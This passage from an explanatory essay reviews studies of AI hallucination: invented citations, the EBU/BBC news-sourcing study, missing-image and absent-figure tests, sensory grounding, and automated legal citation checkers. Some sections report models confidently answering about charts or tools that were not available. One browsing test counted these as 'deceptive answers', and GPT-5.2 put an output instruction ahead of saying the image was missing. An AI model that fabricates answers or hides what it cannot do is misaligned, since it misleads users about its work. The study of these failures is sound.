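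The models may not have read those papers. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a search result, so they might have seen only a title and abstract and filled in the rest. Fan and colleagues also suggest that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper. This suggestion fits the statistical account.

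In other subjects, search helped less reliably. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated slightly more on legal questions with search (36%) than without it (34%), but this small difference could be due to chance. In programming, where hallucinations are made-up software packages and functions, search halved GPT-5.2's rate from 32% to 16%, but Opus's rose from 26% to 29%.

Reasoning sometimes did more than search. Without web access, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions fell from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at the highest setting, even though extra reasoning gives a model no new source and no new link between words and things. But more reasoning made almost no difference to Opus, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at the medium setting than at the low one.

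In the subjects that required citations, models also tended to hallucinate more in later answers in a conversation, partly because each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect sources in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

These rates are much higher than those OpenAI publishes, but the tests differed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five areas, including law and current events. OpenAI used prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT and counted factual errors, while Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and also counted true claims that the cited source didn't support. Both used AI judges. In a check of just over 120 claims, HalluHard's judge agreed with human markers on about 88% of judgments about whether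 a source supported a claim. In a check for the original GPT-5, OpenAI's judge agreed with people on 75% of claims, although OpenAI thought the judge was usually right when they differed.

### Who said what in the news

AI assistants show the same gap between getting a fact right and crediting the right source when they answer news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages.

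AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems were more common (31%) than major accuracy problems (20%). The 31% is not a rate of fabricated sources, because it also includes answers that gave no source at all. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists several faults, including invented links and crediting a syndicated story to the wrong outlet.

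Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. Missing reference alone can't explain a gap that large, just as it can't explain the differences between models on AA-Omniscience. A likelier reason is how each company's product finds and displays its sources. These results from 2025 were already somewhat better than those in an earlier BBC study, and the companies have since replaced the models.

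### Questions about a picture that isn't there

A missing file makes a cleaner test than a poor search result, because the model has nothing to misread. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI reported both figures in its GPT-5 announcement and, rounded, in the system card.

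OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations by removing important content from users' requests, disabling tools or making them return errors, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. In a related test with a broken browsing tool, the share of deceptive answers was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole difference. Neither model had an image or web page available, so the improvement did not come from supplying a referent.

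The improvement did not last through the next versions. In December 2025, OpenAI repeated the test with two kinds of prompt. Strict prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and lenient ones did not:

| Model | Answered despite missing image, lenient prompt | Answered despite missing image, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% | 89% |

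OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over reporting that the image was missing. A model that must output an integer can't reply that the chart is missing. The instruction accounts for the 35-point difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not for the rise from 34% to 54% on lenient ones. The comparison with GPT-5's 9% is less certain because OpenAI did not divide the prompts this way in August and may have counted answers differently.

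Later results are mixed. In health conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking sought much less additional context than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. Anthropic tests its models with 500 prompts that refer to an absent attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, and another 500 that call for a tool the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the prompts about unavailable tools. Anthropic's figure for the prompts with missing material was about 94%.

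A supplied document can also lack the answer. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a figure that didn't appear in a long document and recorded how often they avoided making up evidence for it. GPT-5.5 succeeded 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, which worked as an agent, succeeded every time.

GPT-5.5 almost always detects that a document lacks a figure, but it rarely declines a question it can't answer from memory. On AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, according to The Decoder. The model can compare a question with everything in a document, but it can't search its own parameters in the same way to find that a fact is absent. The two tests also use different questions and instructions, which may explain some of the contrast.

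Questions about things that never existed are the most direct test of whether a missing referent makes models fabricate. Fan and colleagues used identical question templates to ask about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real, the opposite of what we would expect if missing referents caused fabrication. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, which give a guess some chance of being right, whereas an invented work leaves none. Gemma 2 2B could hardly tell an obscure basketball player from an imaginary one, so newer and larger models may be better at making this distinction.

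### Does it help to train on images?

Researchers have tested whether language alone teaches a model what people learn through their senses. They ask models to rate words, then compare the answers with standard sets of human ratings. One set, the Lancaster norms, records how strongly people experience a concept through each sense and through moving different parts of the body.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn some aspects of concepts from text alone, including how emotional a word is and how easily people can picture what it stands for. On sensory and motor aspects, the models showed a noticeable gap from people. One would expect this pattern if a lack of such experience affects what a model learns.

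The gap is only partial, however. *The Grounding Gap* cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which models recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text. The 2023 paper, which also considered models that learn from both language and vision, found signs that adding sensory input doesn't make a model steadily more human-like. It suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough.

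Such experiments measure how well a model's concepts match people's, which is only loosely related to whether its statements are true. For example, a model could underrate how much smell matters to the concept of coffee and still cite a paper about coffee correctly.

Models that can process images still fabricate. GPT-4o can process images, but a fifth of the works it cited in mental health reviews did not exist. The o3 model had learned from enough images to answer questions about charts, which may have made it more likely to answer when the chart was missing.

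HalluHard allows a rough comparison between text-only models and models that accept images. Without search, the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated at an average rate of 76%. Three OpenAI models that accept images had rates of 72% (GPT-5), 76% (GPT-5-mini) and 85% (GPT-5-nano). If images made a large difference, even GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, should have done at least as well as DeepSeek. The models also differ in size and training, which could hide a modest benefit from images. A better experiment would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included images, and give both the same questions.

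Even that experiment would mostly concern questions about what things look like or how they fit together, because images are little help in answering questions about a birthday or a contract's definitions.

### What automatic citation checkers catch

If models keep producing false citations, software could catch them before a judge has to. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a reason not to wait for better models. The study had eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. GPT-3.5 fabricated or misidentified about a quarter of its case citations. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best 2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also left more to check, because they cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

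The researchers tested language models as checkers, running them as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. For the test, they took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 model-written descriptions of court decisions.

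The next table shows how many errors GPT-5 caught. The earlier figures come from a blog post by the same researchers, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

| Error | Earlier test | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | Over 80% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97% | Over 80% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 83% | 95% |
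| The case doesn't support the claim | 84% | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | 18% | 53% |

A lookup can expose an invented case or a mismatched name, so these errors best fit the idea that the problem is a missing link to records. Supplying that link makes nearly all of them detectable. To find the other errors, a checker has to read the decision itself. The checker must also compare every part of the citation, since a chimeric citation can carry a valid identifier.

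False alarms are the bigger practical problem. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran on Opus 4.8, about 76% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 63% of the errors. Errors are rarer in real filings than in this test, so a higher share of the flags would probably be false.

Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations to cases that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, apparently because it treated a failed search as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed another 40 cases through other sources. İlter's software had made the same mistake with scientific papers.

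The poor results for page numbers have a similar cause. Official page numbers often appear only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, and an agent can't work out a page number by reasoning if the text doesn't contain it.

Checking is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts contained at most two citations. One complete brief in Liu and colleagues' collection had over 1,000. They limited GPT-5 to 30 steps, and it missed many errors because it reached that limit, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed.

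The agent did find more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted. Lawyers had made them years before a chatbot could have caused them. One brief cited volume 216, page 659 of a series of law reports, but the case was in volume 276.

Better access to records would improve such checkers without any change to the models. Canada has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, and a tribunal there has told people who use AI that they can verify a case with "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that someone without a lawyer is able to do the same. CanLII has so far kept automated agents out, so Canadian litigants can search it by hand but can't have a free checking program do it for them.
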